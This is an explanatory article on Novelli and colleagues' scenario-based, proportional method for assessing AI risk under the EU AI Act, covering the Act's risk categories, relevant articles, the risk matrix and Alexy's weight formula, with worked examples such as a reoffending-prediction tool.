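# The scenario-based, proportional method for assessing AI risk under the EU AI Act (Novelli, Casolari, Rotolo, Taddeo and Floridi, 2024)

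## What the method is for and which decisions under the AI Act it could serve

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and attaches legal duties to AI systems according to the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. In March 2024, a few months before the legislature finished the text, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues published a method for working out how large that risk is in a particular case. Their paper, *AI Risk Assessment*, argues that the Act sorts AI systems too coarsely and proposes judging each system in the setting where people use it.

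The authors find four risk categories in the Act:

| Risk category | Examples | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; manipulation that causes significant harm | Prohibition |
| High | Safety components of cars or medical devices; systems for hiring, education, policing, border control or the courts | Risk management, technical documentation, a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market, monitoring afterwards |
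| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | A duty of transparency towards the people who encounter the system |
| Minimal | Spam filters, AI in video games | Voluntary codes of conduct |

Most of the Act concerns high-risk systems. A system is classed as high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it professionally.

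### Sorting by field of use

Suppose two private employers buy the same program for ranking job applicants. One has recruiters read every application and uses the ranking only to decide which to open first. The other rejects everyone below a cut-off without human review. The chance that an able candidate loses a job to a flaw in the training data differs a great deal between the two, yet both are employment uses that count as high-risk under the AI Act.

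Novelli and colleagues object that sorting AI systems into risk categories by field settles conflicts between values too early, and for every case at once. Restricting a system protects some values, such as privacy or equal treatment, but sets back others that the system would have advanced, such as public safety or efficient trials. Whether a restriction is justified depends on how much harm the system threatens, which varies with the data, the people affected and the safeguards already in place. The rules are therefore too strict for systems that are less risky than their category implies, and too lenient for those that are riskier. They argue that the Act treats legal norms like technical standards, which a product either meets or fails, even though legal norms compete and someone has to weigh them.

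This argument rests on the structure of the law. The article doesn't include a survey of systems that the Act has put in the wrong category, and in early 2024 there could hardly have been one, so it leaves open how often this happens. Novelli and colleagues also concede that sorting systems by field makes them easier for authorities to approve and monitor.

### The authors and the history of the article

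Claudio Novelli, the first author, worked in the Department of Legal Studies at the University of Bologna, as did Federico Casolari and the legal theorist Antonino Rotolo. Mariarosaria Taddeo was at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and Luciano Floridi was at Bologna and Yale.

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues wrote three papers on the method before the AI Act was final. *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 preprint, was based on the European Parliament's compromise text of 11 May 2023. A five-page opinion piece from the same year covered the version that Parliament approved on 14 June and used a large language model as its example. The journal *Digital Society* received the full article in September 2023 and published it on 7 March 2024. The Act is dated 13 June 2024.

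In the preprint, Novelli and colleagues thought the best solution would probably be to revise part of the regulation. In the 2024 paper they proposed only to recalibrate it during implementation, and added a section on three ways to do so. The 2024 paper also mixes drafts of the Act. Its list of categories follows the text of May 2023, while elsewhere it cites a consolidated version of January 2024. As a result, some of its article numbers and some of its statements about who must do what do not match the law as adopted.

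In the first stage of the method, an assessor describes one AI system in one concrete setting, using four components of risk borrowed from climate research (hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response). The assessor then reads a risk level off a matrix of likelihood against severity. In the second stage, the assessor tests that level with a formula by the legal theorist Robert Alexy, which weighs the harm that restrictions on the system would do to the values it serves against the importance of protecting the values it endangers. If the two are far out of balance, the system should move to another risk level.

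### Re-sorting systems by scenario

The most ambitious use of the method is to apply the Act's four risk categories to scenarios instead of fields, so that the same system could be unacceptable in one setting, high-risk in another and minimal-risk in a third. Novelli and colleagues would leave the text of the Act largely unchanged. For each field already on the Annex III list, the Commission would set which risk factors count, which outside risks assessors must include, such as liability risk, and how much weight each legal principle carries in the abstract. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, could do this work. National supervisory authorities would then build the scenarios and run the proportionality tests in individual cases, which would give them more power than the Act does. The Commission would supervise them, and the Court of Justice would make the final ruling on whether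 an assessment respects the core of the Union's fundamental values.

Novelli et al. rate this the least practicable of their proposals, because the Act grew out of product safety law and its drafting was already so far along. The adopted text supports this judgement. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated version, Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, the two quantities that the method's first stage estimates. But Article 6 classifies a system as high-risk according to its provider's intended use, not this definition, and has no procedure for a national authority to put the same system in different categories in different places.

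Article 7 comes closer to the method. It lets the Commission add a use to the Annex III list if the use falls within a field already listed and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there. The Commission must consider eleven criteria, several of which correspond to the method's four components. They include the data the system processes and how autonomously it acts (hazard), its ability to affect many people (exposure), whether those people depend on the outcome or are in a weaker position than the deployer (vulnerability), and how far existing EU law already prevents the harm (response). The Commission must also consider the magnitude and likelihood of the system's benefits, so the assessment includes the values the system serves.

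The Act has no rule for combining the eleven criteria. Novelli and colleagues offered their method for this kind of comparison, so it could serve here with little adaptation. However, the Commission would be deciding for a whole type of use across the Union, not for one system in one setting. A favourable balance would also not be enough to remove a use from the list, because the systems must no longer pose any significant risk and the removal must not lower the overall level of protection.

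The provision most like the whole method is in Article 5 of the Act (Osborne Clarke's text), which lists the prohibited practices. Police may use live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places only for a few purposes, including finding abducted people. Except in urgent cases, a judge or an independent authority must first find the particular use necessary and proportionate. They must consider how serious, how probable and how large the harm would be without the system, and how the system would affect the rights of everyone concerned. This is already a case-by-case weighing of a concrete scenario, though it uses no numbers.

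### Showing that a listed system poses no significant risk

Under the May 2023 draft of the AI Act, a system on the high-risk list would count as high-risk only if it also posed a "significant risk", which depended on severity, intensity, probability, duration and the people it might affect. The draft gave no method for combining these factors. Novelli and colleagues proposed theirs so that deployers could show that their systems belonged in a lower category. They considered this use more practicable than reclassifying every system, because the draft already allowed for it. They would have liked to extend it to prohibited systems as well.

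The legislature kept the exit and narrowed it. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk where it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. This applies where the system meets any one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
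- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not there to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment that matters to one of the listed uses.

These four conditions describe the system's part in a decision and do not include severity, probability or duration. On the natural reading, a system that meets none of them stays high-risk however favourable its scenario. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means evaluating personal aspects, such as likely performance at work, by automated processing of someone's data. The program that ranks job applicants almost certainly does this, so even the careful employer cannot use the exemption. The exemption also does not cover prohibited systems, whose exceptions are listed individually in Article 5.

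The decision also belongs to a different party from the one Novelli and colleagues had in mind. Under Article 6(4), the provider makes it, documents it before the system goes on the market, registers the system and hands over the documentation if a national authority requests it. At that point the provider knows the intended use but may know little about the school or police force that will buy the system. A deployer can mainly raise a system's risk category. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's duties. Article 6 gives the deployer no matching right to argue for a lower category.

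The method could therefore play a supporting role. A provider could include a scenario in its documentation to support the claim that a system's risk is not significant. The method may be more useful under Article 6(6), which allows the Commission to add or modify conditions when there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. A collection of well-documented scenarios might supply that evidence, though the change must not decrease the overall level of protection.

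### Running internal risk management

Novelli and colleagues also propose using their method for a third purpose, the risk management system that Article 9 requires for every high-risk AI system, and they think this use is practicable too. They describe risk management as a task for deployers, although the adopted Act assigns it to providers. It involves identifying known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimating them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, adding any that emerge from monitoring after release, and adopting measures against the risks identified.

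The first stage of the method suits these steps well. An assessor who has listed the sources of hazard and traced how they combine can better judge which risks are foreseeable, and one who has also recorded existing safeguards can see where another would help. Because the provider does this work before any single setting is known, the scenarios have to cover the kinds of setting in which customers will use the system. Article 9(3) also limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gaps in liability law and lost innovation, which the method includes in a full scenario, fall outside that duty.

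The second stage fits the Act less easily. The draft that Novelli and colleagues read required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". They compared this with a British principle for dangerous industries, under which a firm must keep reducing risk until further sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Article 9(5) as adopted requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", and any remaining risk must be acceptable. The word "acceptable" leaves room for balancing, and Article 9(4) mentions an appropriate balance in how providers implement the measures. Even so, it is hard to see how a provider could skip a feasible design change because a formula had found that it would interfere too much with the system's purpose.

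A deployer's own assessment falls under Article 27. The duty, as adopted in 2024, covers public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and some others, such as firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). Before they deploy a system from the Annex III list, other than one for critical infrastructure, they must assess its impact on fundamental rights. This includes identifying the people it is likely to affect in the specific context and the specific harms those people face, which amounts to describing a risk scenario. They then notify the market surveillance authority of the results on a template that the AI Office has to develop (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 27*).

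Of all the decisions under the Act, this one comes closest to what Novelli and colleagues mean by assessing a system in its real setting, and they suggested their proportionality test for it. It has less effect than they hoped, because the assessment applies only to systems that are already high-risk, and a reassuring result does not change a system's category. The two private employers would not have to make one.

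### Cost and uneven enforcement

Novelli and colleagues anticipate the objection that their method takes too much work. Assessing a scenario with many interacting factors takes longer than checking a system against a list in an annex, and they accept that in the short run this might deter firms from investing in AI or deploying it. To reduce the burden, they suggest that the Commission could identify the main risk factors for each field in advance, that software could automate part of the assessment, and that the scheme could start with a few deployers, perhaps those with less risky systems. In the long run, they argue, better-fitting risk categories would save more in compliance costs than the assessments add, but they estimate neither amount. The savings also depend on assessments being able to lower a system's risk category, which few can do under the adopted Act.

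The other objection is that if national authorities judge scenarios, the same system may face different rules in different member states, which the Act is partly meant to prevent. Novelli et al. reply that accurate risk assessment must take context into account, and that a rational procedure, supervised by the Commission and ultimately controlled by the Court, would limit the differences.

This answers the objection only where results differ because the facts differ. Two authorities could also score the same facts differently, and Novelli and colleagues themselves mention the backsliding on fundamental values in some EU countries. As a safeguard, they propose that the Commission set the abstract weight of each principle for everyone. Yet they also accept that nobody can assign compulsory numerical values to fundamental rights in advance. If the weights are only indicative, much of the uniformity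 is lost.

### The position in late 2026

None of the later instruments adopts the two-stage method, though a draft European standard shares some of its first stage. The largest change is to the timetable. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, came into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the duties for systems on the Annex III list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also changed the high-risk category, again based on the AI's function. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component of a product, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

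The European Commission published draft non-binding guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, after missing the 2 February deadline. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version. The general part of the guidelines ties classification to the intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, contracts and advertising, and the help they offer consists of worked examples. The definition of intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use", so a provider can influence the result by describing the setting narrowly and consistently, but this falls well short of estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.

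The AI Office was still developing the Article 27 template in mid-2026, according to Aona's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a vendor's guide. The duty to carry out the assessment now starts with the other Annex III duties in December 2027. Until the template appears, how deployers should weigh one right against another remains unsettled, and the method's second stage is at least a candidate for doing this.

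The standards are late as well, which was one reason for the postponement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. The standards matter because a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

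The standard closest to the method's subject is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from May 2026 whose German public enquiry ran until 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). It has providers identify hazards, "risk scenarios" and hazardous situations, then estimate the probability and severity of harm. An annex covers criteria for acceptable interference with fundamental rights, which is the question behind the method's second stage. The draft's resemblance to the method probably comes more from product safety practice than from climate research, since its introduction names product safety as its basis. Providers must set objective criteria for the risk they will accept, but the draft specifies no acceptable level, so two providers with the same system could still accept different levels of risk.

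## Building a risk scenario and reading off a risk level

The first stage of the method comes from climate research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, attributes the risk from a heatwave to the heat itself, the people and property exposed to it, and whatever makes them susceptible to it, such as poor housing. *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Mach and colleagues, 2021) adds a fourth component, the response to the danger, and describes how the factors behind each component affect one another. Novelli and colleagues apply this framework to AI because they think risk in both fields depends on context and on many interacting factors.

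### Determinants and drivers

The four components are the determinants of risk, and the specific factors within each one are its drivers.

- Hazard is the source of possible harm. In AI, its drivers include biased data, a model whose workings nobody can inspect, and mistakes in coding or supervision.
- Exposure is what the hazard can reach. This may be people, goods or the environment, but under the AI Act it mostly means rights and values, such as health, equality or access to education.
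- Vulnerability is whatever makes the exposed people or things susceptible to harm. Its drivers include poverty, age and ill health, and also a lack of bodies to supervise the system.
- Response covers the measures already in place against the harm, such as rules on data quality, human oversight, or the impact assessments that EU data protection law requires.

Novelli and colleagues use "response" more narrowly than Simpson and colleagues, whose main innovation was to treat responses as a source of risk. Planting crops for bioenergy, for example, cuts emissions but can displace food crops. Novelli and colleagues accept that responses may raise risk as well as lower it, but in practice they use the term for safeguards and deal with the harm that regulation causes under a separate heading.

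### How drivers interact

Simpson and colleagues distinguish three levels of complexity in risk assessment: considering one driver for each determinant, several interacting drivers, or several interacting risks. In the European heatwave of 2018, heat, drought and strong winds together led to severe wildfires, which an assessor looking only at heat would have missed. Novelli and colleagues place the AI Act at the lowest level.

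Drivers can interact in three ways. In an aggregate interaction, they arise independently and add to the overall risk. A system may, for example, have biased data, a coding mistake and a faulty connection to another device. In a compounding interaction, drivers have a particular effect when combined. Unrepresentative training data, for instance, does more damage if the model is also overfitted, which means it follows the quirks of that data too closely. In a cascading interaction, one driver sets off others. If nobody can see how a model produces its outputs, its operators may be unable to predict its behaviour, and then unable to control it or keep it secure.

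The same three labels apply to interactions between AI risk and other kinds of risk, which Novelli and colleagues call extrinsic. In their example, a system misdiagnoses skin cancer because of bias, in a country whose liability law is too old to settle who is responsible, so the patient faces both a wrong diagnosis and unclear law.

Ancillary risks are risks that regulation creates or increases. Banning an AI system, for example, removes its benefits, may discourage innovation, and may leave people with a worse replacement.

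### A system that predicts reoffending

Novelli and colleagues illustrate the first stage with a system that estimates, during a criminal trial, how likely the defendant is to reoffend. The last column shows which of the two inputs to the risk level each determinant affects.

| Determinant | Drivers in this case | Affects |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Opacity; unreliability; outdated, incomplete or misused training data; doubt whether the score measures what it should | Likelihood and severity |
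| Exposure | Defendants; equality, culpability, transparency, the right to a defence, an efficient trial | Severity |
| Vulnerability | Ethnicity, economic conditions, education; judges, lawyers and defendants who cannot interpret the score | Severity |
| Response | Standards for data, checks for bias, human oversight, a ban on using postcodes | Likelihood |

The assessor then looks for interactions between risk factors. Poor data may make the system overestimate reoffending in some ethnic groups, and opacity raises the risk further because nobody can trace the error. If the process is transparent, lawyers can find the bias and have it corrected, so the risk is lower even with equally poor data. Existing discrimination also raises the risk, since the system tends to reproduce it.

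The exposed values can also conflict. A system that uses only depersonalised data to promote equal treatment may ignore a defendant's efforts at rehabilitation, which matter for individual justice.

The extrinsic risks that Novelli and colleagues mention include lawsuits over unjustly prolonged detention, which could deter investment in AI. The ancillary risks include barriers to entering the market and, if the system is banned, the loss of its benefits. Without the system, judges would presumably go back to estimating the risk themselves, with their own errors and biases.

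Some of these assignments are too simple. A judge who cannot interpret a score is less likely to catch an error, so this vulnerability affects likelihood as well as severity. A response can reduce severity, since a fast appeal shortens the detention that follows a wrong score even though it doesn't prevent the error. A lack of oversight could also count twice, as a vulnerability and as a weak response. Novelli and colleagues want extrinsic and ancillary risks to count towards the total, but they don't say whether these change the likelihood, the severity or neither.

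### The legal status of such a system

Novelli and colleagues treat the system as prohibited, following the draft of May 2023, which banned predictions of offending or reoffending from personality traits, location or past criminal behaviour. The ban in the adopted Act is narrower. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, Article 5(1)(d) prohibits AI that assesses or predicts the risk of a person committing a crime only where the assessment rests solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. It does not prohibit AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Recital 42 bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, explaining that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, not on what an AI predicts from their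 nationality, debts or type of car.

Annex III, point 6(d), covers much of what the ban leaves out. It lists systems that law enforcement authorities, or others on their behalf, use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending "not solely" on the basis of profiling (as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The European Commission's examples of high-risk uses include tools that criminal courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending. Because these tools profile people, the exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply to them. The examples also include tools for probation officers, on the ground that a conviction is a verifiable fact linking the person to a crime.

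A court's reoffending tool is therefore normally high-risk, but it is prohibited if its prediction is based solely on a profile. To prevent evasion, the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices require anything else the prediction is based on to be "real, substantial, and meaningful", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The tool's category depends on the basis of its prediction, not on how likely a wrong score is to harm a defendant in a particular court, which is what the scenario is meant to assess.

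### The risk matrix

Once the assessor has a likelihood and a severity, the risk level comes from a matrix with five bands for each:

| Severity | 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.80–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
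| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

The numbers along the top of the matrix are likelihoods, which Novelli and colleagues label as percentages. They also describe the highest band as almost certain, so the numbers must be fractions of one. They name the severity levels but don't define them. In a footnote, they concede that others might draw the matrix differently, for example by rating a moderate harm with a likelihood of 0.20 to 0.40 as high risk.

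Novelli and colleagues assume, rather than work out, that the reoffending system's risk level is unacceptable, as in the draft law, and go on to the second stage. The matrix would give that level only if the harm were major with a likelihood of at least 40%, or serious with a likelihood of at least 60%.

The OxRec algorithm shows how demanding this is. The Dutch probation service used it about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation found OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data, breached privacy law and risked discriminating, and that the justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it. Even if every misjudgement had done someone major harm, a likelihood of 25% per case would have made OxRec high-risk on the matrix, not unacceptable.

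### The missing step from drivers to numbers

The largest gap in this stage is that the article gives no rule for turning drivers and their interactions into a likelihood band or a severity level. An assessor may know that opacity compounds the effect of biased data without knowing whether it raises the likelihood of harm from 15% to 18% or to 50%. The climate framework doesn't help much, because Simpson and colleagues' account of the 2018 heatwave maps which drivers acted on which but does not calculate a combined likelihood.

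Ferrigno, Rotolo, Novelli and colleagues (2025) reuse the reoffending case in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*. They say that more hazard drivers or weaker responses make harm more likely, and that more intense hazards, more sensitive exposed assets and greater vulnerability make it more severe. They don't say by how much, and they leave a formal model and algorithms to future work. A 2023 opinion piece by Novelli and colleagues applies this stage to a large language model, but it lists the drivers without assigning a likelihood or a severity. Other researchers don't appear to have published an application or a test of the method.

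Safety engineers have methods for this step, such as fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) review these techniques in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* and argue that scenario building should be combined with estimates of the likelihood and severity of each path from hazard to harm. An event tree follows a hazard through successive steps and multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it.

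To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the reoffending system overestimates the risk in 25% of cases, the judge fails to correct 40% of those errors, and half of the uncorrected errors lead to longer detention. The chance that a given defendant wrongly spends longer in detention is then 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 5%. If the system is so opaque that the judge corrects no errors, the chance rises to 12.5%.

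The calculation reflects how error and opacity compound, but the risk level read off the matrix does not. If wrongly prolonged detention counts as a serious harm, both versions of the system are minimal-risk.

### Testing the matrix

The following checks are new. They do not come from Novelli and colleagues, and they need only the matrix and some arithmetic.

A major harm with a likelihood of up to 20% is rated limited risk, the same level as a negligible harm that is almost certain. A defendant could face nearly a one in five chance of a major harm from a system whose only legal obligation was transparency. Yet a light harm with a likelihood above 60% is rated high risk. If risk is likelihood multiplied by severity, this ordering makes sense only if a major harm is at most three times as bad as a light one, because 60% is three times 20%. That seems far too low. In the second stage, Novelli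 and colleagues score the importance of protecting a value as 16 when that importance is major and 1 when it is light.

The matrix's lenient risk level is reasonable for a major harm with a remote likelihood, say one in a million. But the lowest likelihood band also includes harms that happen to one person in six. Narrower bands at the bottom of the scale would help separate them.

The serious row has a different problem, since it jumps from minimal to high risk and skips limited. The provider has only voluntary codes of conduct to consider at a likelihood of 19%, but all the duties of a high-risk system at 21%. Few estimates of harm to fundamental rights will be accurate to two percentage points, so the risk level would be close to arbitrary near this boundary.

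The risk level also depends on whether the assessor considers the chance of harm in one case or across many. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm in any one case, which is minimal risk. Over 500 independent cases, the chance of at least one such harm is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, which is high risk. The risk becomes high at 224 cases and unacceptable at 916. At OxRec's rate of use, the system would reach 916 cases in about eight days.

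Real cases are not fully independent, because one flaw in a model can affect many people at once. This dependence makes it less likely that at least one person is harmed, but when harm occurs, it tends to reach more people. Whether or not cases are independent, the matrix gives a stable answer only once someone specifies the event and the period, such as harm to a single defendant or harm to anyone during a year of use.

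### Probability, severity and their combination in the Act

The AI Act's own definition of risk is ambiguous in the same way. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) find several defensible readings of each of the definition's three parts: probability, severity and their combination.

On probability, they too point out that a harm may be unlikely in one interaction but likely over a year, and that some harms are so rare or so new that nobody has data on them. An assessor who relies only on observed frequencies will assign zero probability to a harm that has never occurred, but a Bayesian, who starts from a prior estimate and updates it on the evidence, will not. A cautious assessor might also use the upper end of the plausible range of probabilities, and a lenient one the lower end.

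Severity is hard to measure because many harms to rights leave no visible trace, people perceive them differently, and they have no common unit. Courts sometimes award compensation for them, as when the EU's courts awarded one man €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred his data to a third country. But money makes little sense as a measure of damage to free expression or democracy. Gasiola and colleagues think an ordinal scale, which ranks harms without pricing them, can still work. The matrix's five severity levels form such a scale, but they need definitions before two assessors can be expected to agree.

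Expected risk multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results. Gasiola and colleagues argue that this measure doesn't fit the Act, because an extreme but improbable harm can come out as a small number. They think the Act weighs risks against a system's purpose and the costs of regulating it, and gives priority to severity. For instance, the ban on live biometric identification by police applies regardless of how probable harm is, apart from its listed exceptions. Annex III likewise lists uses with severe effects, and in their view a low probability of harm can then take a system out of the high-risk category under Article 6(3).

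The first part of this argument is convincing, but the part about Article 6(3) is weaker because none of the four conditions there mentions probability. The reoffending tool cannot use the exemption, so probability doesn't enter its classification even as a second step.

If Gasiola and colleagues are right about severity, the matrix departs from the Act for both major and light harms. An assessor who put severity first would not lower a major harm to limited risk merely because its likelihood was below 20%, and would probably not rate a light harm as high risk just because it was common.

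They also warn of "risk hacking", in which providers and deployers choose whichever interpretation gives them the lower category. A firm that counts only observed harms has a reason to collect less data, because harms it never records have an estimated probability of zero. The matrix is open to the same tactic, because the provider of the system with a 0.1% chance of harm would naturally report the figure per case. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. For that system, the matrix would then give three different results (minimal, high and unacceptable risk), and a regulator would still have to decide which one counts.

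## Testing whether the risk level is proportionate

The risk level from the matrix reflects only the harm an AI system may cause, not what is lost by restricting it. Novelli and colleagues therefore treat the level as provisional. The assessor keeps it only if the restrictions that come with it are proportionate. To judge this, the assessor compares the value the system exists to advance with the value it may harm.

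### Gross disproportion

Novelli and colleagues start from the British safety principle "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which divides risks into three ranges. It rules out intolerable risks except in extraordinary circumstances and requires only good practice for broadly acceptable ones. In the tolerable range between them, the test of gross disproportion determines when a firm may stop adding safeguards. They place prohibited AI systems in the intolerable range, high-risk and limited-risk systems in the tolerable range, and minimal-risk systems in the broadly acceptable range.

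As an invented example, suppose a safeguard costs €1.2 million and prevents harm worth €1 million. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects it because the cost exceeds the benefit. ALARP would normally require it because the cost is only slightly higher than the benefit, but would not require it if the safeguard cost €50 million.

ALARP doesn't define when a cost becomes "grossly" disproportionate, and Novelli and colleagues want a number for that threshold. Cost-benefit analysis could supply one, but it handles uncertain costs and benefits poorly and expresses everything in a single unit, usually market prices. They accept it as a preliminary input for costs that have a price, but reject it as the final test because the assets at risk under the AI Act are mostly fundamental rights, which EU law treats as constitutional principles.

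The drafts of the Act differed on how much weight to give cost, if any. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, trace the dispute to medical device law. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 took the phrase "as far as possible" from that law but left out its condition that reducing risk must not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. In 2010 the Commission had objected to a device standard that treated the phrase as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and the standard's European version then excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about when risk reduction could stop, and some consultants advised firms to keep their cost analysis in a separate document.

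Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that the strict wording encouraged firms to hide the weighing of costs. They preferred Parliament's June 2023 version, which required the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible". They suggested ALARP as a possible compromise.

The adopted Article 9(5) kept "technically feasible" and dropped "reasonably". Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, still reads the high-risk rules as a form of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), in which risk reduction can stop once further measures would be grossly disproportionate. This reading would suit the method, but it relies on the general principle of proportionality because Article 9(5) contains no such limit. Teichmann also notes that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as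 bias or loss of privacy.

### Alexy's three tests

For a measure of disproportion that needs no prices, Novelli and colleagues turn to Robert Alexy's theory of how courts resolve conflicts between constitutional principles. A restriction must pass three tests:

- **Suitability.** The restriction must actually promote the value it is supposed to protect. A ban on the reoffending tool would fail if judges working without it treated defendants no better.
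- **Necessity.** There must be no other restriction that protects this value at least as well and interferes less with the competing one.
- **Proportionality in the narrow sense.** The more a restriction sets back one value, the more important it must be to protect the other.

Novelli and colleagues think the first two tests will often be inconclusive, because AI systems affect many values at once and an option that is better for two values may be worse for a third. The last test then weighs those values against each other.

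In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy (2003) illustrates that test with two decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In the first, tobacco companies objected to compulsory health warnings. The court found that the warnings interfered only slightly with the companies' freedom to pursue their trade, while the health risks of smoking were serious, so the warnings were clearly justified.

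In the second case, the satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later used a demeaning word for his disability. A lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 Deutschmarks. The Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression. In its satirical context, the first insult did only light or moderate harm to the officer's rights, so it could not justify damages. The second insult did serious harm, so the award could stand for that one.

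### The weight formula

Alexy expresses this weighing as a ratio. Novelli and colleagues use a simplified version:

W = (Ix × Wx) / (Cy × Wy)

| Symbol | Meaning | Reoffending case |
|---|---|---|
| x | The value served | Safety |
| y | The value exposed | Criminal culpability, the principle that punishment depends on guilt |
| Ix | How far the restrictions of a risk category interfere with x | 16 |
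| Wx | How much x matters in general, whatever the case | 4 |
| Cy | How important it is to protect y in this scenario | 4 |
| Wy | How much y matters in general | 4 |
| W | The weight of x relative to y in this case | 4 |

The interference score is 1 if the risk category is minimal, 2 if limited, 4 if high and 16 if unacceptable. The importance of protecting the exposed value is 1 if light, 2 if moderate, 4 if severe and 16 if major. The two general weights, which Alexy calls abstract weights, use the same numbers.

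Novelli and colleagues accept a result between 1 and 4. Above 4, the category is too strict because its restrictions harm the value the AI system serves far more than the need for protection justifies. Below 1, the category is too lenient for what is at stake. In either case, the assessor should consider another category.

For Alexy, by contrast, a restriction fails if the ratio is above 1 and is justified if it is below 1. A ratio of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which leaves the decision to the legislature. On his basic scale of 1, 2 and 4, awarding damages for "born Murderer" scores 2 or 4, depending on whether the harm was moderate or light. The award failed in court, but it would fall within the range that Novelli and colleagues accept. The tobacco warnings score 1/4, which is clearly justified for Alexy but too lenient on the new range.

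Part of this difference is deliberate. Alexy asks only whether the state may impose a restriction, whereas Novelli and colleagues also ask whether the restriction is strict enough. Allowing results up to 4 also follows ALARP, which allows a safeguard's burden to exceed its benefit.

The lower limit is harder to defend, because a restriction that fully protects an important right and hardly interferes with the value served scores well below 1 and therefore fails. The formula has no term for how well a restriction works, so it treats a light burden as weak protection.

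### The reoffending case

For a ban on the reoffending tool, Novelli and colleagues calculate (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, which is just within the range, so the ban passes the proportionality test.

The paper misdescribes some of its scores. It presents 16 as the interference of the "high-risk category" with legal certainty, although 16 is the score for a ban and the value served in the example is safety. It also calls a score of 2 "light", but 2 is moderate on its scale.

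Novelli et al. calculate the result only for a ban. The table below extends the calculation to all four categories and to every level of importance, keeping the two abstract weights equal so that they cancel out. These figures and the variations in the rest of this section are new. Results in bold are within the accepted range.

| Risk category | Light (1) | Moderate (2) | Severe (4) | Major (16) |
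|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable (16) | 16 | 8 | **4** | **1** |
| High (4) | **4** | **2** | **1** | 0.25 |
| Limited (2) | **2** | **1** | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Minimal (1) | **1** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The reoffending case belongs in the "severe" column, with results of 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A ban and high-risk treatment both pass, so the formula is consistent with both the draft of May 2023, which banned such tools, and the adopted Act, which normally treats a court's tool as high-risk. The formula narrows the choice to one category only when the importance of protection is major.

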